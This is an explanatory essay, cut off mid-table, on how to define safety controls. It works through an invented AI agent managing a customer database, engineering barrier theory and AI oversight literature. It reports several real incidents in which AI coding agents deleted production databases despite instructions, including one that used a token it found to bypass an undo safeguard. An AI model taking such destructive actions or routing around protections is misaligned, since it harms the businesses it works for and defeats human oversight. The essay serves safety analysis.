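# What Counts as a Safety Control: Mechanism and Demonstrated Effectiveness

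## What is a safety control, and why does the definition matter?

A safety control is a measure that people put in place to prevent a dangerous situation or to limit the harm if one arises. Examples include relief valves on boilers, fire doors in hotels, and machine guards, which Britain's Factory and Workshop Act of 1878 required. Engineers, auditors and regulators often mean different things by the term, though they mostly assume that they agree. *What is a safety 'control'?*, a 2026 systematic review by Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell, found no agreed definition in the safety literature. It also found that writers used "control" interchangeably with "barrier", "defense" or "safeguard" without saying whether the terms differed in meaning.

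Some of this is loose wording, but people also disagree about what makes a measure a control. Some count a measure as a control because of its purpose. Others count it only if it could stop the accident, or only once someone has shown that it does. Companies that run AI systems adopted the word from older industries and inherited the disagreement.

### One agent and seven measures

Take an invented company that keeps its customers' details and orders in one database and has handed the upkeep of that database to an AI agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe such an agent as a large language model inside software that lets it plan a step, act through its tools, observe the outcome and repeat. This one merges duplicate accounts and corrects addresses. It runs its commands on the live system, so a mistaken command reaches real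 customers' records at once. The company's main worry is that the agent will permanently delete those records, and it has seven measures against that:

1. A written instruction in the agent's standing directions: do not delete customer records.
2. Restricted database permissions. The agent's account has no right to delete whole tables.
3. Human approval. Software holds any command that would destroy data until an employee approves it.
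4. An automated monitor, a separate program that checks the agent's commands as they run and alerts staff to suspicious ones.
5. An activity log of every command and its time.
6. A stop switch with which an employee can cut the agent off from the database.
7. Backups, which staff can use to restore lost records.

Suppose two careful auditors read the same files, talk to the same staff and agree on every fact. One of them, the function auditor, reports seven controls because each measure has a safety function. Official usage gives her some support. The US Department of Energy's *Hazard Control(s)* describes hazard controls by their purpose and includes management programs alongside physical equipment. Her count also gets some support from Reid and colleagues, who list controls that "could in principle" address a failure and treat checking whether they function as a separate activity.

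The other auditor, whom we can call the evidence auditor, reports fewer than seven because he counts a measure only when the company can show him evidence that it works. His total therefore depends on what the company has tested. For the permissions, he might ask to see someone log in with the agent's account and try a forbidden command. For the backups, he would want to see a restore, since a backup that nobody has ever restored from may be unreadable. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, after a coding agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, the agent's user, Grigorev, added more backups and began daily restore tests.

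A July 2025 incident also gives some support to the evidence auditor's suspicion of written instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives during a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent changes to live systems. The freeze clearly had a safety function, but it did not stop the deletion.

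The function auditor still has a reasonable case for listing an untested measure. The measure may work well, and listing it makes somebody responsible for it and lets others ask when its first test is due. If it is dropped from the list for lack of evidence, it may never be tested.

Older industries have the same argument over measures similar to the company's human approval. In a permit-to-work system, a worker needs signed permission before starting a dangerous job, such as welding near a fuel line. Raheemy and colleagues traced how different schemes classify the permit. It is a "paper barrier" in one, a lower-tier safeguard in another and a soft defense in a third, and schemes that list only the most critical controls leave it out. Whether a site manager should count the permit as the main line of protection or as no control at all therefore depends on which scheme the manager uses.

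### The basic vocabulary

The two auditors can at least pinpoint where they disagree if they keep a few ideas separate. A pressure relief valve on a boiler illustrates all of them.

| Term | Plain meaning | On the boiler |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A state of a system that can lead to a loss someone wants to avoid | Steam pressure above what the boiler shell can bear |
| Function | What a control is there to do | Keep the pressure below that limit |
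| Mechanism | The means by which the control should do it | A spring holds the valve shut until the steam pushes harder than the spring; then the valve opens and steam escapes |
| Capable | The design would perform the function under the conditions in which people need it | The opening is wide enough to release steam as fast as the burner can make it at full power |
| Operating | The control is in place, switched on and in use as designed | The valve is on the boiler, at the right setting, and nobody has blocked its outlet |
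| Effectiveness | How far the control reduces the likelihood or severity of harm in practice | How much less often boilers burst with such valves than without them |
| Demonstrated effectiveness | Effectiveness that tests, operating records or other evidence support, for stated conditions | Records showing that valves of this type and age opened at the right pressure and kept boilers within their limits |

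Thomas (2013), in teaching slides on a hazard analysis method, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss when combined with worst-case surrounding conditions. A hazard can therefore exist before any accident happens. The overheated boiler is a hazard even while the boiler room is empty and the shell holds. For the database, the hazard is that live customer records are open to unauthorized deletion, which can be true for months before any are deleted.

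The distinction between function and mechanism comes from engineers who had to clarify the word "barrier". Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, separates the barrier function from the barrier system that carries it out, and recommends naming the function with a verb and a noun, such as "stop engine". Several systems can share one function. In the invented company, the permissions and the human approval both serve to block deletions, but the permissions depend on database software that rejects a command, while the approval depends on an employee who may have clicked through forty harmless requests that morning. An auditor who looks only at function will see two entries of the same kind, and would have to look at the mechanisms to guess which is more likely to let a deletion through.

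A control can also be capable or operating without being both. A relief valve can be in perfect order but too small for the boiler, or it can be the right size but useless because a maintenance crew closed the pipe beneath it and forgot to reopen it. The company's stop switch might have the first problem. If an employee needs a minute to reach it and a deletion takes seconds, the switch can't prevent that deletion, however well it is maintained, though it could still prevent the next one. Monitoring software that someone turned off during an upgrade has the second problem.

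A safety control may work well even if nobody has tested it, as an untested valve might. A test supports conclusions only about conditions like those of the test, so a good result for a new valve on clean steam proves little about a corroded valve six years later.

A safety control can be defined in more than two ways. The function auditor defines it by function and the evidence auditor by demonstrated effectiveness, but a colleague could reasonably require only a capable design, or a capable design that is also operating on the day of the visit.

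The activity log raises a different difficulty because it blocks nothing by itself. Reid and colleagues call logging a foundational control, meaning that it supplies what other controls depend on. Sklet defines barriers more strictly. A barrier function must have a direct and significant effect on the accident, and anything that works only indirectly is a "risk influencing factor". Under that rule, the log could be left off the list of controls even with perfect evidence that it records every command.

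### What hangs on the count

The definition most directly affects the estimate of risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent would destroy records ten times a year if nothing stopped it. Human approval stops nine out of ten of these deletions, and the permissions stop nine out of ten of the rest. If the two do not fail for the same reasons, the expected number is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 losses a year, or one every ten years. Now suppose the company has evidence only that the permissions work. An analyst who gives credit (the amount of risk reduction assigned to a control) only where there is evidence gets 10 × 0.1 = 1 loss a year, ten times the first estimate for the same system.

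A longer list doesn't always produce a more favorable number, because the function auditor can list all seven measures and give some of them no credit. The UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, takes roughly this approach. It has users rate how well each control performs, and the ratings can feed into the evaluation of the risk. Problems arise when people skip the rating and treat the length of the list as a sign of safety. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, warns about diagrams that show training, maintenance and audits as main barriers against an accident when they only support the barriers. Correcting such a diagram can reveal that a plant lacks adequate protection.

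The definition also affects what a company may claim, as one dispute shows. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car rental businesses, with a single call to the firm's cloud provider, Railway. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, accused AI tool companies and infrastructure providers of advertising safety guards that "are not there". PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes him comparing these guards to car airbags that don't deploy because they don't exist.

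Railway's engineer, Abdelwahab, disagreed. He wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company had already built many protections and that the agent had "skipped past them". Customers who deleted a storage volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. But the agent had found an access token on the user's machine and sent its command through an older programming interface, where deletion was immediate and final. Railway also had tokens with narrower access, but this one gave the widest access it offers.

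Both men can point to facts, because the undo window existed in the dashboard but not in the programming interface, which the agent used and which agents tend to use. "We have a control against accidental deletion" was therefore true only of the dashboard, which suggests that such a claim means little unless it specifies the hazard and the route. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to the programming interface, and Abdelwahab wrote that the problem "can't happen moving forward". The function auditor would add the new window to her list immediately, while the evidence auditor would first ask someone to delete a test volume through that interface and recover it.

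After an accident, an investigator has to decide whether a control failed or was missing, and the two findings have different consequences. Raheemy and colleagues write that investigators try to establish which controls people applied and how those performed, which were in place but unused, which were in place but inadequate, and which were needed but missing. Suppose the invented agent ignores its written instruction and deletes the records. If the instruction was a control, it failed, and the investigator will ask why. If a sentence in a prompt doesn't count as a control, the control was missing, and the investigator will recommend building one. Crane used both descriptions of the same incident. Information Age reports his argument that the safeguards in the coding tool and his own firm's project rules had "failed simultaneously", which is a different finding from safeguards that were never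 there.

Norway's petroleum safety authority required companies to know which barriers they had and what each was for, but did not clearly define "barrier". As a result, according to Sklet, specialists disagreed about what counted, companies had trouble knowing how to comply, and the authority had trouble managing its own rules. A rule for AI agents could cause similar problems if it left "control" undefined. If it required only "controls against data loss", the invented company could comply by submitting its list of seven. Requiring controls that the company has shown to work would mean that the company has to run tests, and the regulator has to specify which tests it accepts and how often to repeat them. This would demand more of both, and would give the company little reason to maintain a useful measure that it can't afford to prove effective.

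### A control and being in control

The word "control" has two meanings here. A control is a single measure, such as a stop switch. Being in control is a state of the whole system in which the people responsible know what it is doing and can keep it within acceptable limits. Reid and colleagues use both meanings, writing of prevention and recovery controls and also of "meaningful human oversight and control" over complex systems.

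Neither guarantees the other. The company could have all seven measures working and still not be in control, for instance if the monitor sends alerts to an inbox that nobody reads at night, while the only person allowed to use the stop switch is on leave. It could also be well in control with far fewer measures, if it gave the agent a copy of the database to work on and had an employee carry over the changes. STAMP, an accident model by the engineer Nancy Leveson, puts the whole-system sense first. As Raheemy and colleagues summarize it, accidents happen when a loop of action and feedback fails to enforce limits on the system's behavior, which can happen even if no single component fails.

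The difference matters more as counting controls becomes more common. Raheemy and colleagues note that some modern safety thinking defines safety as the presence of controls rather than the absence of injuries. That is sensible, because a plant can avoid injuries by luck, but it can lead people to treat a full list of controls as proof that someone is managing the risks. Railway keeps offsite disaster backups whether or not customers ask for them, and it eventually recovered PocketOS's recent data. But the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on screen, and Crane spent two days rebuilding his customers' bookings from a three-month-old copy.

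## How does something act as a control?

The function auditor counted all seven of the company's measures because each has a safety function, but she didn't explain what gives a measure that function. The fullest engineering answer comes from Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2012) calls the limits on a system's behavior "safety constraints", and people set up controls to enforce them. Traditional models instead describe an accident as a chain of failures, each causing the next.

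*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how engineers derive the constraints from the hazards in STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the hazard analysis method based on STAMP. The engineers invert each hazard. The company's hazard is that live customer records are open to unauthorized deletion, so the constraint is that live records must not be open to unauthorized deletion. Engineers also write constraints for when the hazard arises anyway. If the records become exposed, the company must find out and must prevent or limit the loss. The permissions help enforce the first constraint, and the backups help with the second. Neither constraint mentions permissions or backups, because designers who write a solution into the constraint may overlook a better one.

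### The control loop

Most enforcement involves a controller that acts on something, checks the result and acts again. The company's stop switch is a more useful example here than the usual thermostat.

The employee at the switch is the controller. Her process model is her picture of what the agent is doing and what it will do next. She chooses what to do using a rule, such as "cut the agent off if it starts deleting customers", which *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) calls the control algorithm. Pressing the switch is her control action, and it affects the controlled process, which is the agent's work on the database. Feedback, such as an alert from the monitor or a message confirming that the agent has lost its connection, then updates her process model, and she decides whether to do anything more.

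One control loop can also sit above another. The agent is a controller too, since it sends commands to the database, reads the results and picks its next command. Leveson and Thomas describe aircraft automation similarly: it controls the aircraft's physical systems while the flight crew controls it. The company therefore has two process models, and either can be wrong. The agent may be treating the live database as a test copy, while the employee thinks the agent has finished for the day.

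According to Leveson, a controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process and a way to observe its state. An employee with a working stop switch but no alerts has a goal and a way to affect the process, but she cannot observe its state, so her model will soon be out of date.

### Constraint, feedback and intervention

The loop suggests that a measure can constrain what can happen, give a controller feedback about what is happening, or let a controller change or stop it. I'll call a measure self-sufficient if it does its job without the rest of the loop.

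 Only constraints can be self-sufficient, and even they are so only for a while.

Leveson calls measures that protect by their presence passive controls. Examples include fences, containment vessels and an old railway signal whose weighted arm dropped to "stop" if its cable broke. She also describes a high-power outlet behind a door, with the circuit running through the door so that opening it cuts the power. An active control for the same outlet would need a sensor to detect the open door and a controller to shut off the power. Active controls have to detect a problem, measure it, interpret the measurement and respond before the loss occurs, so they can fail in many more ways.

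The database permissions work much like the door, because the database rejects a forbidden command whether or not anyone is watching. But someone has to keep the list of rights correct. If an administrator widens the agent's rights for a weekend job and forgets to narrow them again, the constraint is gone, and the company will find out only if somebody reviews the rights. Controls can also lapse as their surroundings change. In Leveson's medical example, engineers designed the controls on early pacemakers for adults who would lie quietly in a doctor's office during programming, and then doctors began to implant the devices in children. A constraint can therefore work alone on a given day, but to keep working for years it needs a loop that checks and corrects it.

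Feedback doesn't limit anything by itself, and its value depends on what it measures. Leveson cites major accidents, including Three Mile Island, in which the control panel showed that a valve had received its electrical signal. Operators assumed the valve had moved, but it hadn't. The company would have the same problem if its stop switch displayed "agent disconnected" as soon as someone pressed it, without checking the connection.

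Feedback also has to reach someone who can use it. Leveson and Thomas draw feedback as an arrow from the process up to its controller, and they note that drawing the diagram can expose feedback that goes to people with no power to act on it. If nobody reads the activity log, the diagram has no arrow from the log to a controller. The log could become feedback, but on the functional account it is not yet a control or even a working part of one.

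Much useful information went unused in this way before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Hot gas had leaked past the O-ring seals and eroded them on earlier flights, and engineers had raised concerns about how the seals behaved in the cold. Some people also knew long before the accident that the second O-ring did not provide real redundancy. According to Leveson, that fact never entered the database at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, and the people who decided to launch did not know it.

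The log can become part of a control without being changed. If an employee reads it each morning and can change the agent's permissions, that review may protect today's records, though it comes too late for yesterday's. If a program reads each entry immediately and can block the next command, it can respond in less than a second. An auditor therefore needs to ask who or what reads the log, how soon, and what that reader can do.

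Intervention usually depends on feedback, because the employee has to know when to press the switch. A timer that disconnects the agent every evening is an exception. It reliably prevents overnight deletions without any information about what the agent is doing. But it is a constraint on the agent's working hours, so it doesn't prevent deletions during the day.

### Four ways to go wrong with a stop switch

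A control action can itself be dangerous. STPA sorts unsafe control actions into four types, and Leveson and Thomas maintain that these are provably complete. All four can apply to the stop switch:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The agent starts deleting customer records and nobody presses the switch. |
| Given when harmful | An employee presses it halfway through a merge of two accounts, when the agent has removed the old records but not yet saved the combined one. |
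| Wrong timing or order | The employee presses it after the deletion has finished, or restores a backup before pressing it, so that the agent deletes the restored records as well. |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The switch suspends access for only ten minutes, and the agent reconnects and resumes deleting before anyone has found the fault. |

The interrupted merge shows why Leveson and Thomas insist on stating the context of each unsafe action. Pressing the switch is usually the safe choice. It causes harm only if it interrupts a merge that the database can't undo. The analyst can turn this into a requirement that the database complete each merge entirely or not at all.

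The last type applies only to actions that have a duration. In the handbook's example of a flight crew turning off a brake control unit, that column reads "N/A", because "power off" is a single command. If the company's switch works like that, the analyst still records a premature reconnection, but as a "reconnect" command given too early.

If the agent were left disconnected for too long, uncorrected addresses would pile up and parcels would go astray, but no records would disappear. In STPA, every unsafe action must lead to a listed hazard, so Leveson and Thomas would advise the analyst to check whether the list is missing one.

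The four types cover what the controller does, and STPA analysts separately examine what happens to a correct command afterward. The employee may press the switch at the right moment, but the signal may get lost or the agent may continue through a second connection that the switch doesn't cover. PocketOS's agent used this kind of route. The analyst must do all of this even if the company has backups. STPA is a worst-case method, so it covers each unsafe action whether or not another safeguard might prevent the loss.

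### When every part works

A control loop can fail to enforce its constraint even when none of its parts has broken. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson argues that new technology is changing how accidents happen, and that explanations of accidents have to change too.

The Mars Polar Lander is her best-known example. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected a landing. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded, which was predictable but missing from the software requirements. The software treated a false signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 meters above the surface. The sensors and the software both behaved as their designs implied, but the process model was wrong.

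A protective measure contributed to a 2012 aircraft accident in Moscow. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing but are dangerous in flight, so software prevents pilots from deploying them until the aircraft is on the ground. As Leveson and Thomas describe it, a Tupolev landed so softly in a crosswind that the switches on its wheels did not register its weight, and the reversers stayed closed. The pilots expected them to open and increased engine power to stop faster, which drove the aircraft forward into a highway embankment. The software had done its job, which was to block reverse thrust whenever the aircraft appeared to be in the air.

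Something similar could happen at the company. Suppose the agent applies a poor matching rule and merges thousands of records belonging to different customers with the same name. The written instruction forbids deletion, but not merging. The permissions block the deletion of whole tables, but each merge command affects only a few rows. The approval software classifies merges as updates and allows them, and the monitor does not flag them. The log records every command. The stop switch works, but nobody knows there is a reason to press it. The company keeps backups for thirty days, and the first customer complains after forty, when the backups from before the merges are gone.

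An investigator who looked for a broken part would find none. Using STAMP, the investigator would conclude that the controls were inadequate to enforce the constraint and would recommend redesigning how they work together, perhaps by having the approval software hold any merge of accounts with different addresses. The ability to identify this kind of problem is a strength of the functional account. Testing each of the seven measures against its own specification, as the evidence auditor might, could miss the problem because all seven could pass.

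### Control and oversight in AI

Two recent papers on AI use similar ideas but divide them differently. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. This definition describes being in control, so it applies to a person or an organization rather than to a stop switch. The paper's control loop consists of sensing, decision-making and intervention. Sensing corresponds roughly to Leveson's feedback, and decision-making includes her process model. Constraint is not a separate part of the loop, but the paper describes it as a way to intervene, as when a delivery company steers its drivers through rules and bonuses.

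Chin and colleagues add that a loop must also have enough capacity to counter the disturbances it faces, a requirement they take from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. A heating system with a working thermostat will still lose control of the room's temperature if the heater is too weak for a blizzard or the thermostat takes a reading only once a year. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will actually do. In the company's human approval step, the employee can refuse any command, but if she approves everything after the fortieth harmless request, the capacity she will actually use is close to zero.

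This makes reliability part of being in control but doesn't settle whether a single unreliable measure is a control. The company could use Leveson's terms for its individual measures and Chin and colleagues' terms for the whole arrangement without contradicting itself.

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) disagree with Leveson about individual measures. They worry that laws and standards demand "oversight" and "control" of AI without distinguishing them. In their scheme, control is operational and happens before or during the system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterward or belongs to policy and governance, and it mostly detects failures, corrects them or creates incentives to avoid them. They build on earlier work on company boards, which associates control with the ability to start, limit or end an action, and oversight with watching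 what others do.

The seven measures would fall out roughly as follows:

| Measure | Role in Leveson's terms | Closest class for Manheim and Homewood |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Control action directed at the agent | Control |
| Permissions | Constraint | Control |
| Human approval | Constraint and intervention | Control |
| Monitor | Feedback | Oversight |
| Activity log | Feedback, if someone reads it | Oversight |
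| Stop switch | Intervention | Control |
| Backups | Means of limiting the loss | Oversight |

An auditor using Manheim and Homewood's terms would report four controls and three forms of oversight, while one following Leveson would report six controls or, if somebody reads the log, seven.

The disagreement is mainly about whether a measure that provides feedback but does not act directly counts as a control. Leveson's list of the controls that did not prevent the chemical release at Bhopal includes gauges, monitoring units and safety audits, none of which can stop a leak. Manheim and Homewood classify a measure that only observes as oversight, however well it observes. The two accounts also disagree about institutions. Leveson counts regulation, insurance and the courts as social controls, whereas Manheim and Homewood exclude governance from control and list liability under oversight.

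They do agree, however, that information prevents nothing until someone acts on it. Manheim and Homewood write that preventative oversight ultimately requires control, which is close to what Leveson means by closing the loop.

Their boundary is also less firm than it first appears. In their example of a factory line with a human inspector at the end, a manager can treat the inspector as oversight of an automated line, or treat the line and the inspector as one system with a human control inside it, without changing anything in the factory. The log is similarly hard to classify because a morning review comes after yesterday's commands and before today's.

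Leveson and Thomas care less about such labels. They say that an analyst who mistakes a control action for feedback will usually find the same problems at a later step. That is reasonable in a hazard analysis, which aims to find out how things could go wrong. It is less helpful to a company whose regulator requires "human oversight", because the label can decide whether the company has complied. Manheim and Homewood's distinction is worth keeping for questions of compliance, but Leveson's approach seems better for judging whether the records are safe, because it requires the auditor to connect the monitor to the person who will respond to it.

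### Does this let in almost anything?

One objection to the functional account is that it counts anything meant to help as a control. Leveson's version is open to this objection because she interprets control so broadly that it includes culture and individual self-interest. If self-interest is a control, it is hard to see why a poster that reads "Protect our customers' data" wouldn't be one too. Stricter definitions of a barrier avoid this problem by requiring a direct effect on the accident.

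The objection is partly wrong, because good intentions don't satisfy Leveson's conditions. A controller must be able to affect the process. An unconnected stop switch can't do that, even if the company meant it to work, and the unread log doesn't provide feedback. Leveson and Thomas also say that influence alone isn't control. Pilots who declare an emergency cause air traffic control to respond, but they don't control it, because they have no authority over it and aren't responsible for managing the airspace. Similarly, a customer's complaint might lead staff to disconnect the agent, but the complaint would be feedback rather than control.

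But the conditions set no minimum strength for a control. The stop switch qualifies even if it is too slow to prevent most deletions. The poster might also qualify, since it is a weak attempt by management to influence the employees who approve commands. The written instruction clearly qualifies, because it is a command from the company to the agent, and Leveson and Thomas say that control does not imply obedience.

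STPA can define controls this broadly because putting a control on its diagram doesn't imply that the control works. The analyst includes the instruction to work out what happens when the agent doesn't follow it. Safety researchers have begun to apply this kind of analysis to internal coding agents. Copying the controls out of the diagram and presenting them as a list of protections is misleading, because the list no longer shows what each one depends on. In the company's case, the analysis would show that if the agent ignores the instruction and deletes customers one at a time, the permissions won't stop it, and preventing the deletions will depend on the employee who approves its commands.

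## Must a control be shown to work before it counts?

Most engineering definitions of a control don't require anyone to show that it works. They require less, such as a protective purpose, a way to check the measure's performance, or a design that could stop the accident. The evidence auditor's rule is stricter. The closest established practice is in the chemical industry, where analysts may include a safeguard in a risk calculation only if it meets certain conditions.

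### A protective purpose

Sklet defines safety barriers as means "planned to prevent, control, or mitigate undesired events or accidents". "Planned" implies that reducing risk is one purpose of the barrier, though not necessarily the main one. A pipe on an oil platform is there to carry oil and gas, but it also keeps them from escaping, which Sklet counts as a barrier function.

Sklet's definition includes planned measures that turn out not to work. It also leaves out protection that nobody planned. Suppose the company's database is so slow that deleting every customer would take all day, and someone would notice before it finished. The slowness protects the records, but it isn't a barrier under this definition. That seems right, because an engineer who speeds up the database next month won't know that the delay was protecting anything.

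The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a control by its effect in ISO 31000, its general standard on risk management. The 2009 edition defined a control as a measure that is "modifying risk". The 2018 edition changed this to a measure that "maintains and/or modifies risk", as quoted in ERA's *Control*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency. The addition presumably covers measures that stop a risk from growing, such as a monthly check that the agent's database rights haven't widened. ISO also allows "conditions" to be controls, so the slow database might be one.

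Under ISO 31000, a measure can be a control even if it has no effect. Either wording could suggest otherwise, but a note to the 2018 definition states that controls may not always have the effect that people intended or assumed. A company can therefore list its written instruction as a control, but the listing is not evidence that the instruction has changed the risk.

### Why training isn't a barrier

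Sklet mentions the objection that the definition covers almost anything, which is also an objection to Leveson's account. It had some basis, since the published diagrams from one Scandinavian method of accident investigation seemed to include nearly every organizational influence on an accident as a barrier.

Sklet's reply depends on describing a barrier at the right level. Sklet distinguishes the barrier function, the barrier system that carries it out, and barrier elements, which are parts of a system that can't perform the function alone.

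*A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) describes a British fuel depot where ships deliver kerosene and ethanol to storage tanks. Each tank has a high-level alarm that sounds in the control room and at the jetty. An operator who hears it contacts the ship and the staff on site, who stop the pumps and shut the valves. In Sklet's terms, the function is "stop flow", and the alarm, the operator, the pumps and the valves are all elements of one system. The tank will overflow if the alarm doesn't sound or nobody acts on it, so listing these elements as four controls would count the same barrier four times.

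The function auditor has a smaller version of this problem. She lists the monitor and the stop switch separately, although they are parts of one barrier system against a deletion in progress. Using Sklet's terms would shorten her list before anyone asked for evidence that the controls work.

Training affects the accident less directly. It may improve the operator's response to the alarm, but it does not itself stop the fuel, so it is one of Sklet's risk influencing factors. Other examples are the competence of a person who checks someone else's work and the testing of gas detectors. An analyst should still study these factors, but list them separately from the barriers they affect.

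This rule is harder to apply than it looks. Sklet's own diagram of a leak includes inspection for corrosion as a barrier, although inspection prevents a leak only if somebody then repairs the pipe. Testing a gas detector also finds a fault for somebody to fix, yet Sklet treats the test as an influence rather than a barrier. The difference may be that the inspector checks the pipe, whose failure would start the accident, while the tester checks a barrier. If so, a daily review of the agent's merges could be a barrier, while a weekly test of the monitor would only support one.

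Sklet's requirement of a direct and significant effect also concerns what would happen if the barrier's function succeeded. How often and how fast it succeeds are part of a separate description of the barrier's performance. An instruction that the agent usually ignores could therefore meet the requirement, because an agent that obeyed it would not delete the records.

### A standard that someone can check

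The International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), which represents large mining companies, adds a condition. Its 2015 guide, ICMM's *Critical Control Management*, defines a control as an act, an object or a combination of the two that someone intends to prevent or mitigate an unwanted event. The guide also includes a decision tree with three questions:

1. Is the measure a human act, an object or a system?
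2. Does it prevent or mitigate an unwanted event?
3. Is its performance specified, observable, measurable and auditable?

A measure counts as a control only if the answer to all three questions is yes. ICMM says that training, supervision, maintenance plans, rules, procedures, management plans and risk assessment techniques are not controls. A management plan might describe a control, and a risk assessment might lead someone to think of one, but neither prevents an accident by itself. ICMM excludes them for a practical reason. Mining companies draw "bowtie" diagrams, with the causes of an accident on the left, its consequences on the right, and controls on the lines between. If a team adds every plan and procedure, people pay less attention to the few measures that directly affect the accident.

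The third question is whether someone could check the measure, even if nobody has yet. A critical control is one whose failure would significantly increase the risk even if the other controls remained. ICMM's example is an enclosed cab that protects a truck driver from diesel particulates. The company specifies that the air pressure inside must be high enough to keep particulates out, that an alarm must sound if the pressure drops too far, and that the intake filter must be more than 99% efficient. Mechanics inspect the filter every 500 hours and replace it every 1,000. If 5% of inspections and tests find ventilation problems that nobody fixes before the truck returns to service, the company has to shut down the operation, review the control or investigate.

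A team could write all of this down before testing a single cab. ICMM tells teams to identify possible new controls alongside existing ones, and nobody can prove that a control works before it is built. The tree's second question doesn't require proof of prevention, because the team answers it from the design, several steps before verification starts.

Checking starts later and is ongoing. ICMM warns that companies must not take an absence of accidents as evidence that controls work, because one control can fail without consequence if another still works. If a critical control underperforms, the company must investigate, then either improve it or remove its critical status. The guide also reproduces a method from member companies that grades controls by how much they rely on people. Under this method, a measure that depends mainly on individual skill still counts as a control, but even the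 best of these is rated inadequate for the most severe events.

The tree may also exclude less than ICMM's list of non-controls suggests. The guide's sample bowtie for diesel exposure includes "'No idling policy' followed" and "Diesel vehicle maintained to plan", so it seems that following a policy can count as a control even though the policy itself doesn't. The distinction is sensible, because an observer can count idling trucks, but it also lets a team bring back an excluded item by rewording it. The company's written instruction might return as "agent follows the no-deletion instruction in every session", which an auditor could check against the activity log. The reworded entry would be more useful than the original, because the company would have to find out how often the agent obeys.

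Jim Joy, one of the three consultants who developed the ICMM process, writes in an article for the publisher Wolters Kluwer that if nobody can measure a control's status against defined specifications, "it cannot be a control". Joy still wants companies to pay attention to things that don't meet this condition. At a chemical plant near the ocean, where salt air corrodes the relief valves, the best sign of rising risk might be the state of the anti-corrosion program. Managers can track that program closely without calling it a control.

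ICMM decided to revise its guidance after deaths at its members' operations rose from 33 in 2022 to 36 in 2023 and 42 in 2024 (International Mining, *ICMM to revise critical control management guidance following fatality rise*, 2025). The new edition, published in April 2026, merged the guide with a separate document on implementation. Nkomfe's *ICMM updates critical control management guide to strengthen mining safety* (2026) reports that the new edition has stronger criteria for identifying, implementing and verifying critical controls, more direction on governance and leadership, and new maturity assessments and readiness checks. The 2015 edition already contained a tool for judging a company's maturity, so the maturity assessments may be a smaller change than they sound. ICMM also expanded the sections on common difficulties such as staffing, training and monitoring performance (*ICMM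 unveils updated safety framework for global mining operations*, 2026).

These changes emphasize verification more, but they do not require proof that a control works before it counts as one. Nkomfe reports that ICMM wants companies to verify critical controls regularly to confirm that they "remain effective in practice". A company must already have identified something as a control before it can verify it in this way.

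CIM Magazine's *ICMM highlights the need to strengthen critical controls* (2026) reports that ICMM assessed 26 fatal incidents for its 2025 figures. The main control failure was poor execution in 19 of them and inadequate design in five. Only two involved controls that were absent or that nobody had identified. In most of these incidents, then, the company had apparently already listed the right control, so listing it would not have helped. ICMM concluded that companies should test whether a control will work when they need it, instead of only checking that it exists. The figures don't measure how often controls work, because they leave out the occasions when a control prevented a death.

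### Earning credit

Chemical engineers have a stricter standard for a narrower purpose. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a simplified way to estimate how often a particular accident will happen despite the safeguards against it. *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, explains the method's origins. Project teams, analysts and managers used to argue about how many layers of protection a plant needed and how strong each had to be. Sometimes an emotional appeal or the loudest or most persistent person decided the matter. In the late 1980s an American industry association recommended "sufficient layers of protection", a phrase that leaves open how many are sufficient.

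LOPA is a calculation, so its users need a rule for which safeguards to include. Primatech explains that a safeguard counts only if it is an independent protection layer, which must at least be effective, independent and auditable. AIChE's glossary entry *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* defines such a layer as a device, system or action that is "capable of preventing" the accident. Neither the event that starts the accident nor the action of another layer may impair it.

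The word "capable" refers to what the layer can do, which is more than Sklet's "planned" requires, so an undersized relief valve would not qualify. AIChE's seven core attributes for these layers go beyond design to include validation, maintenance, auditing, access security and management of change. The company's database permissions might fail on management of change if an administrator could widen the agent's rights without anyone having to review it.

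In LOPA, a safeguard that doesn't qualify for credit is still called a safeguard, but the analyst calculates as if it weren't there. The evidence auditor could adopt almost the same rule if he were willing to say "no credit" instead of "no control".

### Two controls on one tank

Consider a fuel tank with two controls against overfilling. One is a trip, which automatically shuts the inlet valve when the fuel gets too high. The other is an alarm that tells an operator to shut the valve by hand. Suppose that something goes wrong with the filling once every ten years, so that the tank would overflow 0.1 times a year without protection. The trip fails on 0.01 of demands, meaning one in every hundred occasions when the tank needs it. The alarm response fails on 0.1 of demands. (These figures are invented, and estimating real ones is a separate problem.)

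Chambers describes the procedure. The analyst first works out how often the accident would happen without any risk reduction, then takes account of each layer, and finally compares the result with a target. To get the result for the tank, she multiplies the starting frequency by each control's chance of failure:

| Situation | Calculation | Overfills a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst credits both controls | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
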